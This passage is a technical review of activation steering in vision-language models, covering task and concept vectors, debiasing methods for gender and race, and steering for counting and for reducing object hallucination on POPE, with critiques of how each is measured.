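The same doubt applies to the four concept categories. Deng and colleagues extract those vectors with a prompt such as "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image," and by the last text position the activation already makes certain words more likely. The vector for disgust can therefore include a component that promotes the word "unpleasant," along with anything that represents the scene. The color vectors of Savietto and colleagues avoid this problem because they come from image tokens at the projector's output, before the model combines those tokens with the question.

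Deng and colleagues offer a measure of faithfulness as evidence that their vectors represent real visual concepts. It divides the change in the concept word's score from steering by the change from showing the concept. Its values range from 0.78 to 0.98, but a value near 1 can follow from the arithmetic alone. Let w be the row of the output table for the word "cat". If they add the vector v after the last layer, and we ignore rescaling, steering raises the score by w·v for each image. Showing the cat raises it by w·[h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)], which averages to w·v over the pairs used to build the vector. The ratio is then exactly 1 for any word, whatever the vector represents. At earlier layers the ratio need not be 1, but the measure still tests only one word's score.

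Deng and colleagues also added entity vectors while the model described a plain white image or random noise. The concept word's score rose most on the white image, as expected if the vector promotes words regardless of the picture, but the model rarely wrote the word. Although the score rose less on noise, the model wrote the word more often. The researchers propose that the model checks the concept against the picture and rejects it when the picture is blank, whereas noise contains textures that the model can mistake for an object. Another possible explanation is that a description of a blank white image has no natural place for a noun like "cat".

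Some steered descriptions do more than insert a word. After the researchers added the concept "flower" to the model's activations for a picture of a brass instrument, the model described the flared opening as a metallic flower and its rings as golden petals. Steering could have changed how the model represents the instrument, but the description could equally come from the language model fitting "flower" into an accurate description of a trumpet. These examples can't show which explanation is right.

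The evidence for a changed representation is therefore much stronger for color than for the concepts that Deng and colleagues tested. A version of their method closer to the color experiment would add the "fish" vector only to the image tokens that show the drinking glass in a picture of fruit, then ask the model what is in the glass and what is in the bowl. If the vector changes how the model represents the picture, the model should report fish only in the glass, and it should also answer questions that depend on the fish but don't name it. If the vector mainly promotes the word "fish", the word should become more likely in both answers.

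## Using task vectors to select what is reported

A task vector specifies what a model should report about the content already in a picture, such as a food's color or flavor, whereas a concept vector adds content, such as a fish. Luo and colleagues extracted task vectors from written examples and inserted them while models processed pictures. The models answered 31% to 51% of items correctly, compared with 9% to 18% when the same examples were in the prompt. A task vector can therefore determine which question a model answers. This doesn't show that it can make a model rely on color when a question such as "What fruit is this?" leaves the choice of attribute open.

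### From a persimmon to a strawberry

Luo and colleagues specify each task with text examples, image examples, or an instruction. For the task of naming a food's color, a text example pairs a word with an answer, such as "persimmon" with "orange". An image example pairs a photograph of a food with its color, and the instruction is "The color of the food:".

The model reads five text examples in a fixed template, with "Q:" before each food and "A:" before each color. The researchers save the activation at the last colon, at one layer. This activation can depend on the earlier pairs and the last food's name, but not on the last answer, which comes after it. To build a vector from an instruction, they use the activation at its end.

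In a second run, the model receives only a picture, such as one of a strawberry, in the same template, followed by "A:". The researchers overwrite the activation at this colon with the saved vector, at the same layer. This erases any information from the picture already stored at that position, so the remaining layers must retrieve it from the image tokens through attention. If the transfer works, the model outputs "red". Without the vector, it usually describes the picture and almost never gives the answer the task calls for.

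The layer matters because the activation at the colon changes as the model processes the examples. Luo and colleagues used early decoding on Idefics2, one of the three models they tested, and found that roughly the first half of the layers encode little more than the colon. The next 40% yield words that summarize the task, such as "currency", and the last 10% yield the answer. They chose the layer for each model using 30 validation items per task. The best layer was near the middle in Idefics2 and LLaVA-v1.5, and somewhat later in Mantis-Fuyu.

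### How well the vectors transfer

The six tasks ask for a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's color or flavor. Each has 100 test items, and the researchers check only the first token of the answer. The table gives average accuracy on pictures across the six tasks, with food-color accuracy in parentheses. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14% (24%).

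| How the model receives the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% (28%) | 9% (23%) | 18% (21%) |
| Vector from text examples | 32% (53%) | 31% (51%) | 51% (53%) |
| Image examples in the prompt | Not tested | 18% (34%) | 43% (41%) |
| Vector from image examples | Not tested | 20% (50%) | 31% (39%) |
| Vector from text examples in the base language model | 37% (53%) | Not tested | 52% (54%) |

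When the prompt contained text examples, the models often captioned the picture or repeated part of the input. Such prompts are a weak baseline for steering, because a user who wanted to know a food's color would ask directly, and the comparison doesn't include a direct question.

Text examples also seem to work better than image examples, but in Idefics2 the text vector's 8-point lead over image examples in the prompt comes from a single task. When the task was to give the word for an animal's young, the text vector scored 62% and the image examples 12%. Without that task, the text vector averages 48% and the image examples 49%.

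The flavor results are weak too. The vectors from text examples scored 31% to 39%, while always giving the most common flavor would score 31%. If that flavor is "sweet", a vector that only promoted the word "sweet" would do almost as well, so a model's answering "sweet" for a strawberry is weak evidence that the vector made it report flavor. The color scores, by contrast, are well above their baseline of 24%.

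The last row of the table covers vectors taken from Vicuna and Mistral, the text-only models that LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 started as. Luo and colleagues inserted these vectors into the vision-language versions, and on average they worked at least as well as the vision-language models' own vectors. For the same task, the base and vision-language models' vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. The base model's vector probably encodes an instruction such as "give the food's color", which the vision-language model then applies to what it recognizes. It can hardly encode a way of weighing color against shape in a picture, because the base model has never processed one.

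### Whether the color comes from the picture

The correct answer in the food task is the food's "iconic" color, so a model can answer by recognizing a strawberry and recalling that strawberries are red. When Luo and colleagues gave LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2 the name of the food instead of a picture, the same kind of vector scored 63%, compared with 53% with pictures, so these two models don't need to see the color. Mantis-Fuyu scored 28% with names and 51% with pictures, so it may have been reading the color from the picture. Food color was the only task on which pictures helped it.

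Altered pictures would help show whether the model answers from memory or from the picture. *Vision-language classification of Torsades de Pointes risk from pseudo-coloured ECG images* (2026) tested a medical model that matches images with text, and found that color in the images improved its predictions by the same amount whether or not the prompt mentioned color. Because an attribute normally appears in both the image and the prompt, the paper recommends keeping the prompt fixed and comparing images with and without the attribute. A similar control here would keep the task vector fixed and show the model a gray strawberry and a blue one. Answering "red" for both would suggest that the model relied on memory, while answering "blue" for the blue one would show that it used the picture.

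Luo and colleagues also tested a task about shirt color, which is more informative because shirts have no typical color. They took photographs that came with the question "What color is the man's shirt?" and removed the question. Their text examples paired a detailed description of a photograph with the color of the shirt. Idefics2 scored 56% with the resulting vector, compared with 48% with the same examples in the prompt. This is their best evidence that a task vector can make a model report an attribute it has to find in the picture. But they don't publish the score for always giving the most common shirt color, so it is unclear how much of the 56% comes from guessing.

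A vector from image examples scored only 19% on the shirt task. When a photograph is paired with "blue" but no question, the answer could describe the shirt, the sky or a car.

### Answer words and answer format

Early decoding shows that the kind of specification affects what the vector contains. For food color, the vector from text examples yields "yellow", "pink", "green", "purple" and "orange", while the one from the instruction yields "colors", "color" and "colour". The vector from examples may work partly by promoting color words as a group, with the picture or the model's memory determining which one is produced. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a similar division in language models, where some attention heads keep the activation within a region associated with the task and others turn it toward the correct answer.

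Example answers could also bias the vector toward particular colors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples before it. If that is right, five examples of mostly red foods could produce a vector that favors "red", so a researcher should balance the colors across the examples.

Task vectors can encode the answer's format as well as the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this in text-only models, using function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice ones. For the word "salty", the open-ended antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. The multiple-choice vector mainly raised the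 probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because the answers in its examples began with one.

Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from attention heads that respond similarly to a relation in any format. The multiple-choice version raised "sweet" by 35 points. But these vectors worked only when the prompt contained examples of the relation.

Luo and colleagues conclude that text examples, image examples and instructions all lead to a shared task vector. Their text and image examples use the same template and short answers, so comparing them doesn't test a change of answer format. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) finds that instructions and examples produce different, partly overlapping task representations. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that averaging an instruction vector with one from five examples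 improved accuracy by 18% over the example vector alone. They suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally and the examples clarify the output format.

A texture vector taken from multiple-choice questions, such as those Gavrikov and colleagues used, might therefore mostly promote option letters. Researchers should check that it also works with open-ended answers.

### Image-to-image models and visual relations

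*Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) had earlier identified task vectors in MAE-VQGAN, a model that outputs images. The model normally receives a grid containing an example input, the example's output and a new input, and fills in the missing quarter. The researchers averaged the outputs of its attention heads for each task, then used a search algorithm to choose where to insert the averages in place of the example. Compared with giving the model a single example, this reduced average error from 0.618 to 0.453 on coloring gray pictures and from 0.550 to 0.480 on filling in missing regions. On outlining objects, the score rose only from 0.338 to 0.353, less than its variation between test sets. The comparison gives the vectors an advantage because they combine many examples and the search uses labeled images.

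*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* tests whether a vector can select which of several objects in a picture a model reports. Each synthetic image has a central object with one object above it, one below, one on either side and a fifth farther away. The prompt names only the central object, and the vector specifies which neighbor to report. On objects that were not used to build the vectors, Qwen3-VL was right 23.3% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from naming one of the other five objects at random. The researchers then trained the vectors on 1,000 labeled images, keeping the model's weights fixed, and accuracy rose to 72.2%. A vector can select a relation, but most of the accuracy above chance came from this extra training.

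*Where and What Matters* (2025) inserts vectors to replace long lists of examples, and *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) inserts reasoning vectors taken from text. Both judge the vectors by benchmark accuracy, but benchmark accuracy does not show which visual attribute an answer relied on.

### Choosing a task and changing attribute reliance

Luo and colleagues also inserted a task vector when the prompt already contained a different question about the picture. For example, the prompt might ask what is in a bowl while the vector comes from the instruction "What color is the umbrella?" Idefics2 tried to answer the inserted question 36% of the time, compared with 9% when the researchers put that question in the system prompt and 10% when they did neither. GPT-4o judged which question the model was trying to answer, correctly or not, and answers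 that addressed both questions counted as successes. The experiment directly demonstrates that a vector can change the question without changing the picture's influence on the answer to any given question. This effect might explain Golovanevsky and colleagues' results.

Attribute reliance has to be measured with the task held fixed. In the earlier strawberry example, the answer to "What fruit is this?" had a reliance on color of 0.3. For "What color is this?", the probability of "red" might be 0.95 for the red strawberry and 0.05 for the blue one, a reliance of 0.9. A vector that switches the model from the first task to the second makes its output depend much more on color, but only because the task has changed. The model's reliance on color when naming the fruit may still be 0.3. Given the blue strawberry, a model steered with a color task vector should answer "blue", while a vector that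 increased reliance on color when naming fruit would push the answer from "strawberry" toward "blueberry".

Luo and colleagues insert their vector at the last position, after the image tokens. At least in models where each position uses only earlier ones, the vector can therefore change what the model retrieves from those tokens, but not how it encodes the picture. Written questions can also change what the model retrieves. In *TaskVICL* (2026), asking about an object instead of its surroundings made the last position attend more to the object in at least 95% of the images in each of five datasets.

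Text placed before the picture can change the image tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B the prompt "Focus on the color of each object in the image," followed by drawings of colored shapes. They measured how strongly the image tokens encoded each object's color and shape, using averaged vectors like those of Savietto and colleagues. Compared with a plain description of the objects, the color prompt mainly strengthened the encoding of color, and a matching shape prompt mainly strengthened the encoding of shape.

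In a separate test, Song and colleagues asked for the color or shape of an object that the question identified by its position, such as the object to the left of a blue square. They stopped the model from updating that object's image tokens from a chosen layer onward. This reduced the correct answer's lead over the other object's color or shape. Later processing of these tokens therefore affects the answer, but freezing them blocks every update, not just those that strengthen one attribute.

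A researcher could use this effect to test which attributes a model relies on. They would record the image tokens of many pictures after the color prompt and after the shape prompt, and average the differences (color minus shape) to get a steering vector. They would then add this vector to the image tokens of a blue strawberry and ask "What fruit is this?" without either prompt. A shift from "strawberry" toward "blueberry" would suggest that the vector makes the model rely more on color to name the fruit, provided it does not also make the model call a red strawberry a blueberry.

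## Reducing the influence of people's appearance on answers

Developers may want a model to keep some visual attributes, such as a person's apparent gender or race, out of its answers. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) steered two models to mention such attributes less often. By one count, the stronger of its methods cut mentions of race by 56% to 95%, but it reduced mentions of gender much less and sometimes increased them. A model that no longer mentions a person's gender may still give men and women different answers, and most of the paper's measures cannot detect this. Two later studies measured how much answers differed between pictures matched except for apparent gender, and steering reduced the difference in every model they tested.

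### Finding the direction without matched pairs

In a 2025 computer vision workshop paper, Ratzlaff and colleagues use two methods. For Protected Attribute Removal (PAR), they generated 256 synthetic pictures of people and asked the model a direct question about each, such as "What is the gender of the person in the image". The steering direction is the difference between the model's mean activations at layer 18 on these questions and on 256 ordinary picture questions unrelated to the attribute. The two sets use different pictures and questions, so no picture of a man has a matching picture of a woman.

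The other method, PARzero, needs only the user's picture and a list of words for the attribute. The researchers ask the model about the attribute and save the activation. They then calculate the gradient g, which gives the change in each number of the image tokens u that would raise the scores of the listed words, and take one small step in that direction:

u′ = u + ε · sign(g)

The sign function replaces each entry of g with +1 or −1, and the step size ε depends on how large the image tokens are. Running the model again with u′ gives a second activation, and the direction is the difference between the two:

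a = h(x, u′) − h(x, u)

Here x is the prompt. Both methods first scale a to length 1. Then, as the model answers the user's question, they remove the part of each activation that lies along a at every layer of the language model. Savietto and colleagues' color swap starts with the same step, but it then adds a replacement for the part it removed, which these methods don't do.

Steering leaves the image encoder unchanged. Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the two models tested, feeds image features into several layers of its language model, so later layers can bring back information that steering removed. Ratzlaff and colleagues suspect that this design makes the model harder to steer.

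### What happened to mentions

The test images came from three collections. SocialCounterfactuals contains sets of synthetic images that show a similar person, such as a doctor, with different combinations of attributes like race and gender. FACET and DA-COCO contain real photographs with labels for people's apparent attributes. The models responded to five open-ended prompts, such as "Describe the image in as much detail as possible."

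GPT-4o counted the mentions. For gender, it counted pronouns such as "he" and "his" as well as nouns, so one response could contain several mentions. The table gives mentions per 1,000 responses.

| Model and pictures | Gender, unsteered | Gender, PAR | Gender, PARzero | Race, unsteered | Race, PAR | Race, PARzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, SocialCounterfactuals | 1,103 | 842 | 945 | 235 | 46 | 257 |
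| LLaVA-1.5, FACET | 1,095 | 949 | 1,117 | 21 | 1 | 23 |
| LLaVA-1.5, DA-COCO | 2,689 | 2,269 | 2,672 | 82 | 17 | 68 |
| Llama-3.2, SocialCounterfactuals | 1,641 | 1,564 | 1,312 | 437 | 194 | 329 |
| Llama-3.2, FACET | 2,169 | 2,800 | 1,872 | 136 | 24 | 77 |
| Llama-3.2, DA-COCO | 3,396 | 3,589 | 3,801 | 202 | 69 | 163 |

PAR reduced mentions of race in all three collections, but it increased Llama's mentions of gender on FACET by 29%, and PARzero barely changed LLaVA's mentions of race or gender on the photographs. Ratzlaff and colleagues conclude more broadly that both methods reduce mentions in all three collections. Gender may be harder to suppress because English descriptions of a person rely on pronouns.

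The team also counted two-word phrases that begin with a word for the attribute, after removing common phrases with another meaning. These counts differ widely from GPT-4o's. For unsteered Llama on FACET, the phrase count was 2,537 mentions of race per 1,000 responses, while GPT-4o's was 136. For LLaVA on SocialCounterfactuals, PAR increased the phrase count for gender from 358 to 483 but decreased GPT-4o's count.

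Prompting sometimes did better than steering. When the researchers asked Llama to explain the bias in its answer and then correct it, mentions of gender on SocialCounterfactuals fell to 694. The published figures for prompting Llama on age, gender and race are identical for SocialCounterfactuals and FACET, probably because of a copying error, so the comparison on FACET is unreliable.

### A salary gap with no mention of gender

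Suppose two pictures show the same lawyer in the same office, except that the face looks male in one and female in the other. We ask a toy model about each picture, "What does this person probably earn?" Each activation in the model has two numbers. The first is the tendency to mention gender, and the second is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The man's picture gives (4, 1) and the woman's gives (4, −1). The model mentions gender if the first number is above 2 and estimates the salary as $90,000 plus $5,000 times the second number.

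In this model, PAR would find a direction close to (1, 0), because asking about gender raises the first number, while the second averages to zero if the synthetic pictures show men and women equally often. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| | Man's picture | Woman's picture | Mentions of gender | Salary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | "This man probably earns $95,000." | "This woman probably earns $85,000." | 2 | $10,000 |
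| After steering | "This person probably earns $95,000." | "This person probably earns $85,000." | 0 | $10,000 |

Steering has removed every mention of gender but has not changed the gap. Removing (0, 1), the direction that separates men from women, would close the gap by making both activations (4, 0) and both estimates $90,000. The model would still tend to mention gender, but its activation would no longer indicate which one. A real model may encode gender along several directions, so removing one might not close the gap.

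Real models' answers can also vary with a person's appearance without mentioning it. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in 48 photographs of people in six occupations, making ten versions of each that differ in apparent race and gender. In one task, models chose a salary bracket by letter. In another, they saw a portrait with a short biography and recommended a salary as a single number. Neither format leaves room to mention gender, yet GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Llama 3.2 90B all put men in higher salary brackets than women on average. The salary recommendations also changed with the face, though the size and direction depended on the model and the occupation.

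A model's answer can also differ from the associations it encodes. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on pictures of people whose gender was unclear, such as a worker in full protective gear. The models often encoded a female association in the image tokens but answered "male".

### Which outcome the measures detect

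Counting mentions shows only whether a model's responses refer to an attribute. Ratzlaff and colleagues came closer to measuring influence by comparing tone. They used a word-based program to count negative responses for each race group in SocialCounterfactuals. In LLaVA, the difference between the groups with the most and fewest negative responses fell from 20 per 1,000 to 14 with PAR and 11 with PARzero. In Llama, it fell from 41 to 29 with PAR but rose to 49 with PARzero. These figures have no margins of error, and comparing tone would miss the salary gap in the example because the two estimates are equally neutral.

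The researchers also checked how often the models named the person's occupation, but only as an average over everyone. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a model that names "doctor" for 80% of male doctors and 40% of female doctors averages 60%. The average would still be 60% if steering changed the shares to 60% and 60%, or to 90% and 30%. Ratzlaff and colleagues also directly asked LLaVA "What is the occupation of the person in the image?" about FACET photographs. Removing the gender direction with PAR barely changed the average similarity between its answers and the correct labels (from 0.474 to 0.477), but this too is an average over everyone. SocialCounterfactuals comes in matched sets, so the researchers could have measured the influence of gender by comparing how often the model named the occupation for men and for women.

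One published example suggests that steering can sometimes affect what a model infers from a person's appearance, as well as whether it mentions that appearance. Before steering, LLaVA was asked to speak as a man in a photograph and described him as black and "likely living in a developing country". After steering with PARzero, it described a man with dark skin in a workshop and left out the guess about the country. This is weak evidence of a general effect because it is a single pair of responses generated with random sampling.

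### Measuring the gap in answers

Several other teams have tried to make answers depend less on people's appearance, but not all of their tests isolate its influence. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the sparse autoencoder units that respond to gender reduced the imbalance between men and women in InternVL2's "yes" answers by 40% to 50%. The photographs show different people, so differences other than gender could contribute to the imbalance. In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) removed directions associated with biased answers, but they tested this with questions about which gender is generally better at a job, not about the person shown.

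*DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on pairs of pictures from SocialCounterfactuals. Each pair shows a man and a woman, and the model has to answer a question such as "Who is the doctor?" When both are doctors, it should choose each equally often. For each occupation, the gap is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it. The main score is the average of the gaps' absolute values. The paper's method learns by trial and error how to rescale and shift activations, with a reward for answers that go against the model's usual choice for that occupation.

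*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on synthetic pictures of workers, each paired with a version in which the worker's gender was changed. The model chose between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary. The gender gap is how much the probability of choosing an occupation differs between the two versions. The paper's method first shifts the model's activations for the picture toward the other gender, using directions from probes trained on labeled faces. It then combines the word scores from the original and shifted activations to produce the answer.

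The table shows the gap, accuracy on the occupation task, and accuracy on MMMU, a general test of questions about images. The two studies calculate the gap differently, so the gap sizes are not comparable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure task accuracy on pairs in which only one person has the occupation.

| Study and model | Gap, percentage points | Task accuracy | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
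| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, strength 0.2 | 25.8 → 15.4 | 96.5% → 95.7% | 46.0% → 44.9% |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, strength 1 | 25.8 → 8.7 | 96.5% → 80.0% | 46.0% → 37.7% |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B, strength 1 | 26.5 → 15.0 | 95.4% → 95.4% | 46.7% → 47.3% |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Llama 3.2 11B, strength 1 | 30.2 → 23.4 | 94.8% → 88.0% | 37.0% → 36.6% |
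| Xiao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 → 7.9 | 68.5% → 68.9% | 33.3% → 36.7% |
| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL | 15.7 → 4.1 | 77.7% → 76.0% | 38.7% → 40.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, InternVL2 | 16.2 → 9.1 | 76.1% → 78.8% | 50.0% → 49.3% |

A model could also close the gap by choosing at random, so a smaller gap means little if accuracy falls too. Random choice may explain part of the result for Qwen2.5-VL 7B at full strength, where accuracy fell by 16.5 points, but it explains little at a strength of 0.2, where accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. An example from Xiao and colleagues shows the same problem with prompting. Unsteered LLaVA gave "legal secretary" a probability of 94% for one picture of a legal secretary and 77% for the version with the other gender. When the researchers asked the model to explain possible biases before answering, the gap narrowed from 16 points to 10, but only because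 the probability of the correct answer fell to 16% and 6%.

Standard steering vectors did worse than DSO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors from stereotyped and counter-stereotyped examples. The vectors widened the gap from 25.8 to 28.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 30.2 to 37.2 in Llama. In Gemma 3 12B, the overall lean toward stereotypes fell from 18.3 to 8.2 points, but the average gap per occupation rose from 26.5 to 30.9. The overall lean can fall while the gaps grow because a stereotyped preference for male doctors cancels out a counter-stereotyped preference for male nurses.

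Xiao and colleagues also tested a method similar to Ratzlaff and colleagues'. It projects gender out of the picture's activations, without the second step of combining scores. The gap in LLaVA fell only from 23.2 to 22.4 points, and the results for the other two models were similar. Removing a direction associated with gender can therefore leave most of gender's influence on the answer. This does not show that PAR would fail, because PAR removes a different direction and works in the language model.

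The full method of Xiao and colleagues may succeed without making the model rely less on gender. If the shift turned the activations for a man's picture into those for the matching woman's picture, and vice versa, both pictures would produce nearly the same combined scores, even if the model still judged men and women differently in each separate run. That may be enough for someone who only needs similar answers for both pictures.

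## Steering for better accuracy and fewer hallucinations

Researchers also steer models to count better, to judge positions more accurately, or to stop reporting objects that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. These tests have correct answers, but steering can still raise a score just by changing how the model answers. On yes/no questions about objects, two steering methods raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. On the hardest of those questions, the better method's gain was no larger than the model could have achieved by losing its tendency to answer "yes". Response bias is less likely to explain the larger gains in counting and depth, but these gains don't show that the models get more information from the images.

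### Counting and spatial vectors taken from text

Luo and colleagues found that task vectors from a text-only language model still work after developers turn it into a vision-language model. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) use this overlap between the two models to improve visual skills. They collected 20 sentences for each of four concepts (spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities) and marked the words that express the concept, such as "left" for spatial relations. They then ran the sentences through the text-only model.

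They tried three methods, none of which needs images. The simplest, mean shift, takes the difference between the mean activations of the marked words and the other words. The second averages the sparse autoencoder directions that respond most to the marked words, and the third uses the weights of a probe trained to tell marked words from unmarked ones.

When the model answered a question about a picture, the researchers added the vector to the image tokens, the text tokens or both. They did not add it to the answer's tokens, because they wanted to change how the model processes the picture rather than control its output directly. They chose the layer and steering strength using 500 to 600 questions per task from CV-Bench, a benchmark that includes counting and spatial relations. They kept those settings for other benchmarks, where they used only 25 to 50 examples to decide which tokens to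 steer.

The largest gain was in counting. On CLEVR, which shows computer-generated scenes of simple solids, mean shift raised the accuracy of Idefics3-8B from 59.8% to 94.0%. The gain was 15.8 points on What'sUp, a test of the relative positions of household objects, and 6.2 points on an object-localization task. On average, mean shift raised accuracy by 7.6 points, the autoencoder directions by 6.0 and the probe by 3.9. Written instructions such as "Pay close attention to the relative positions of objects in the image" raised it by only 1.0.

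Gan and colleagues suspect that the models could already count but did not apply this ability to pictures. Li and colleagues found almost no improvement in counting when they steered models toward the image, but their pictures showed animals with extra legs, which are probably harder to count than separate solids. Some of the 34-point gain could also come from the form of the answers. A vector taken from number words may make a model more likely to reply with a plain number, which would raise its score if the scoring had missed some correct answers worded differently before steering.

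In a separate demonstration, they added a text-derived vector for "red" to the image tokens of a plain yellow-orange picture. At moderate strength, PaliGemma2-10B called the picture orange. A vector that only promoted the word "red" would be expected to produce "red", so the answer suggests that the vector mixed with the picture's color. But the picture was already close to orange, so a small disturbance might have had the same effect.

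### Vectors taken from written reasoning

*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* introduces LIFT, which builds vectors from worked solutions instead of single words. LIFT runs a model on a question, a solution and the answer, then on the same question and answer without the solution. The vector is the difference between the two runs' activations at the answer's tokens, averaged over up to 500 examples.

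The paper justifies adding a vector with a simplified calculation for one attention head:

o(with solution) = o(without) + μ[o(solution) − o(without)]

Here o is the head's output for an answer token when it attends to the material in parentheses, and μ is the share of its attention that goes to the solution. For one head and one token, adding the right vector therefore reproduces the solution's effect exactly. LIFT uses the same average vector for every question in a benchmark, although both μ and the term in brackets vary between questions.

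Steering with vectors from the text-only base models raised average accuracy on six benchmarks, three of which include pictures, from 66.6% to 68.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 67.8% to 69.0% for InternVL2.5 8B. The average gain across the two models was 1.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 2.45. The prompt stayed the same, so its wording can't explain the gain. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead of steering raised the averages to 67.4% and 68.5%.

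Vectors from the vision-language models themselves improved scores only about half as much as vectors from text-only models. Further training improved the text-only models' vectors but made InternVL2.5's own vector harmful. With that vector, the model's average score fell to 66.6%, and its score on MathVision, a visual mathematics benchmark, fell from 22.7% to 20.1%.

The published scores are weak evidence that LIFT improves vision. The base-model vectors raised scores by an average of about 1.8 points on the text-only benchmarks and 1.0 on those with pictures. The largest gain, 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL, was on StrategyQA, a text-only set of yes/no questions, and the paper doesn't report how often the model answered "yes". The gains on MathVision amount to five and seven of its 304 problems. The paper acknowledges that LIFT cannot directly correct errors caused by inaccurate visual perception.

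### How saying "yes" less often can raise the score

Many hallucination studies use POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. A "yes" is a hit if the object is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Models biased toward answering "yes" produce many false alarms.

Suppose a test asks about 500 present and 500 absent objects, and steering changes the answers as follows.

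| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 475 (95.0%) | 200 (40.0%) | 77.5% | 1.645 − (−0.253) ≈ 1.90 |
| After steering | 414 (82.8%) | 86 (17.2%) | 82.8% | 0.946 − (−0.946) ≈ 1.89 |

The steered model loses 61 hits but avoids 114 false alarms, so it gives 53 more correct answers. Its ability to tell present objects from absent ones has not improved. The usual measure of this ability, called discrimination, is

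d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645, because 95% of the curve lies below that point.

The measure assumes that the model has evidence for each object and answers "yes" when that evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed for both present and absent objects, with equal spreads and with means d′ standard deviations apart. In the example, steering moves the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 standard deviations above the mean for absent objects but doesn't change the evidence. An instruction to say "yes" only when certain might have the same effect.

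Studies that use POPE usually report F1 alongside accuracy:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

F1 does not solve the problem, because it also rises in this example, from 80.9% to 82.8%.

### What two steering methods changed on POPE

Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, replace the fixed vector with a small learned module. The user writes one prompt for the desired behavior and another for its opposite. At each layer, the module compares the activations for these prompts with the current activation x and proposes an adjustment s. A gate then gives each number in s a weight between 0 and 1, and the model continues with

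x + λ(g ⊙ s)

where λ is the steering strength, g is the list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. They trained the module on captions and stories that convey attitudes such as "Learning new skills is overwhelming". To reduce hallucination, they only wrote a new pair of prompts.

*MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds a different steering vector for each question. It runs the model on each support example twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, and subtracts the second activation from the first. For POPE, it uses 1,200 support examples, groups them by the object in the question, and divides each group into clusters with similar activations. A new question gets a weighted mix of the vectors from the three clusters whose representative examples it most resembles.

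Neither paper's main results give hits or false alarms, but the published scores allow a reader to calculate them if half of the objects are present:

hit rate = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

false-alarm rate = hit rate + 1 − 2 × accuracy

POPE has three groups of questions, which differ in whether the absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in photographs (popular), or because they often appear with the objects in the picture (adversarial). In Chen and colleagues' results, the calculated hit rate before steering is 88.8% to 88.9% in every group. This agreement supports the assumption, because the rates should match if the groups share the same present objects. Both studies steer LLaVA-1.5 7B.

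| Method and question group | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerVLM, random | 88.3% → 90.2% | 92.8% → 89.2% | 16.2% → 8.8% | 2.45 → 2.59 |
| SteerVLM, popular | 85.5% → 87.6% | 89.8% → 88.4% | 18.8% → 13.2% | 2.16 → 2.31 |
| SteerVLM, adversarial | 79.8% → 81.5% | 90.2% → 87.2% | 30.6% → 24.2% | 1.80 → 1.84 |
| MAST, random | 88.8% → 89.9% | 88.9% → 88.7% | 11.3% → 9.0% | 2.43 → 2.55 |
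| MAST, popular | 85.1% → 85.8% | 88.8% → 88.7% | 18.7% → 17.1% | 2.11 → 2.16 |
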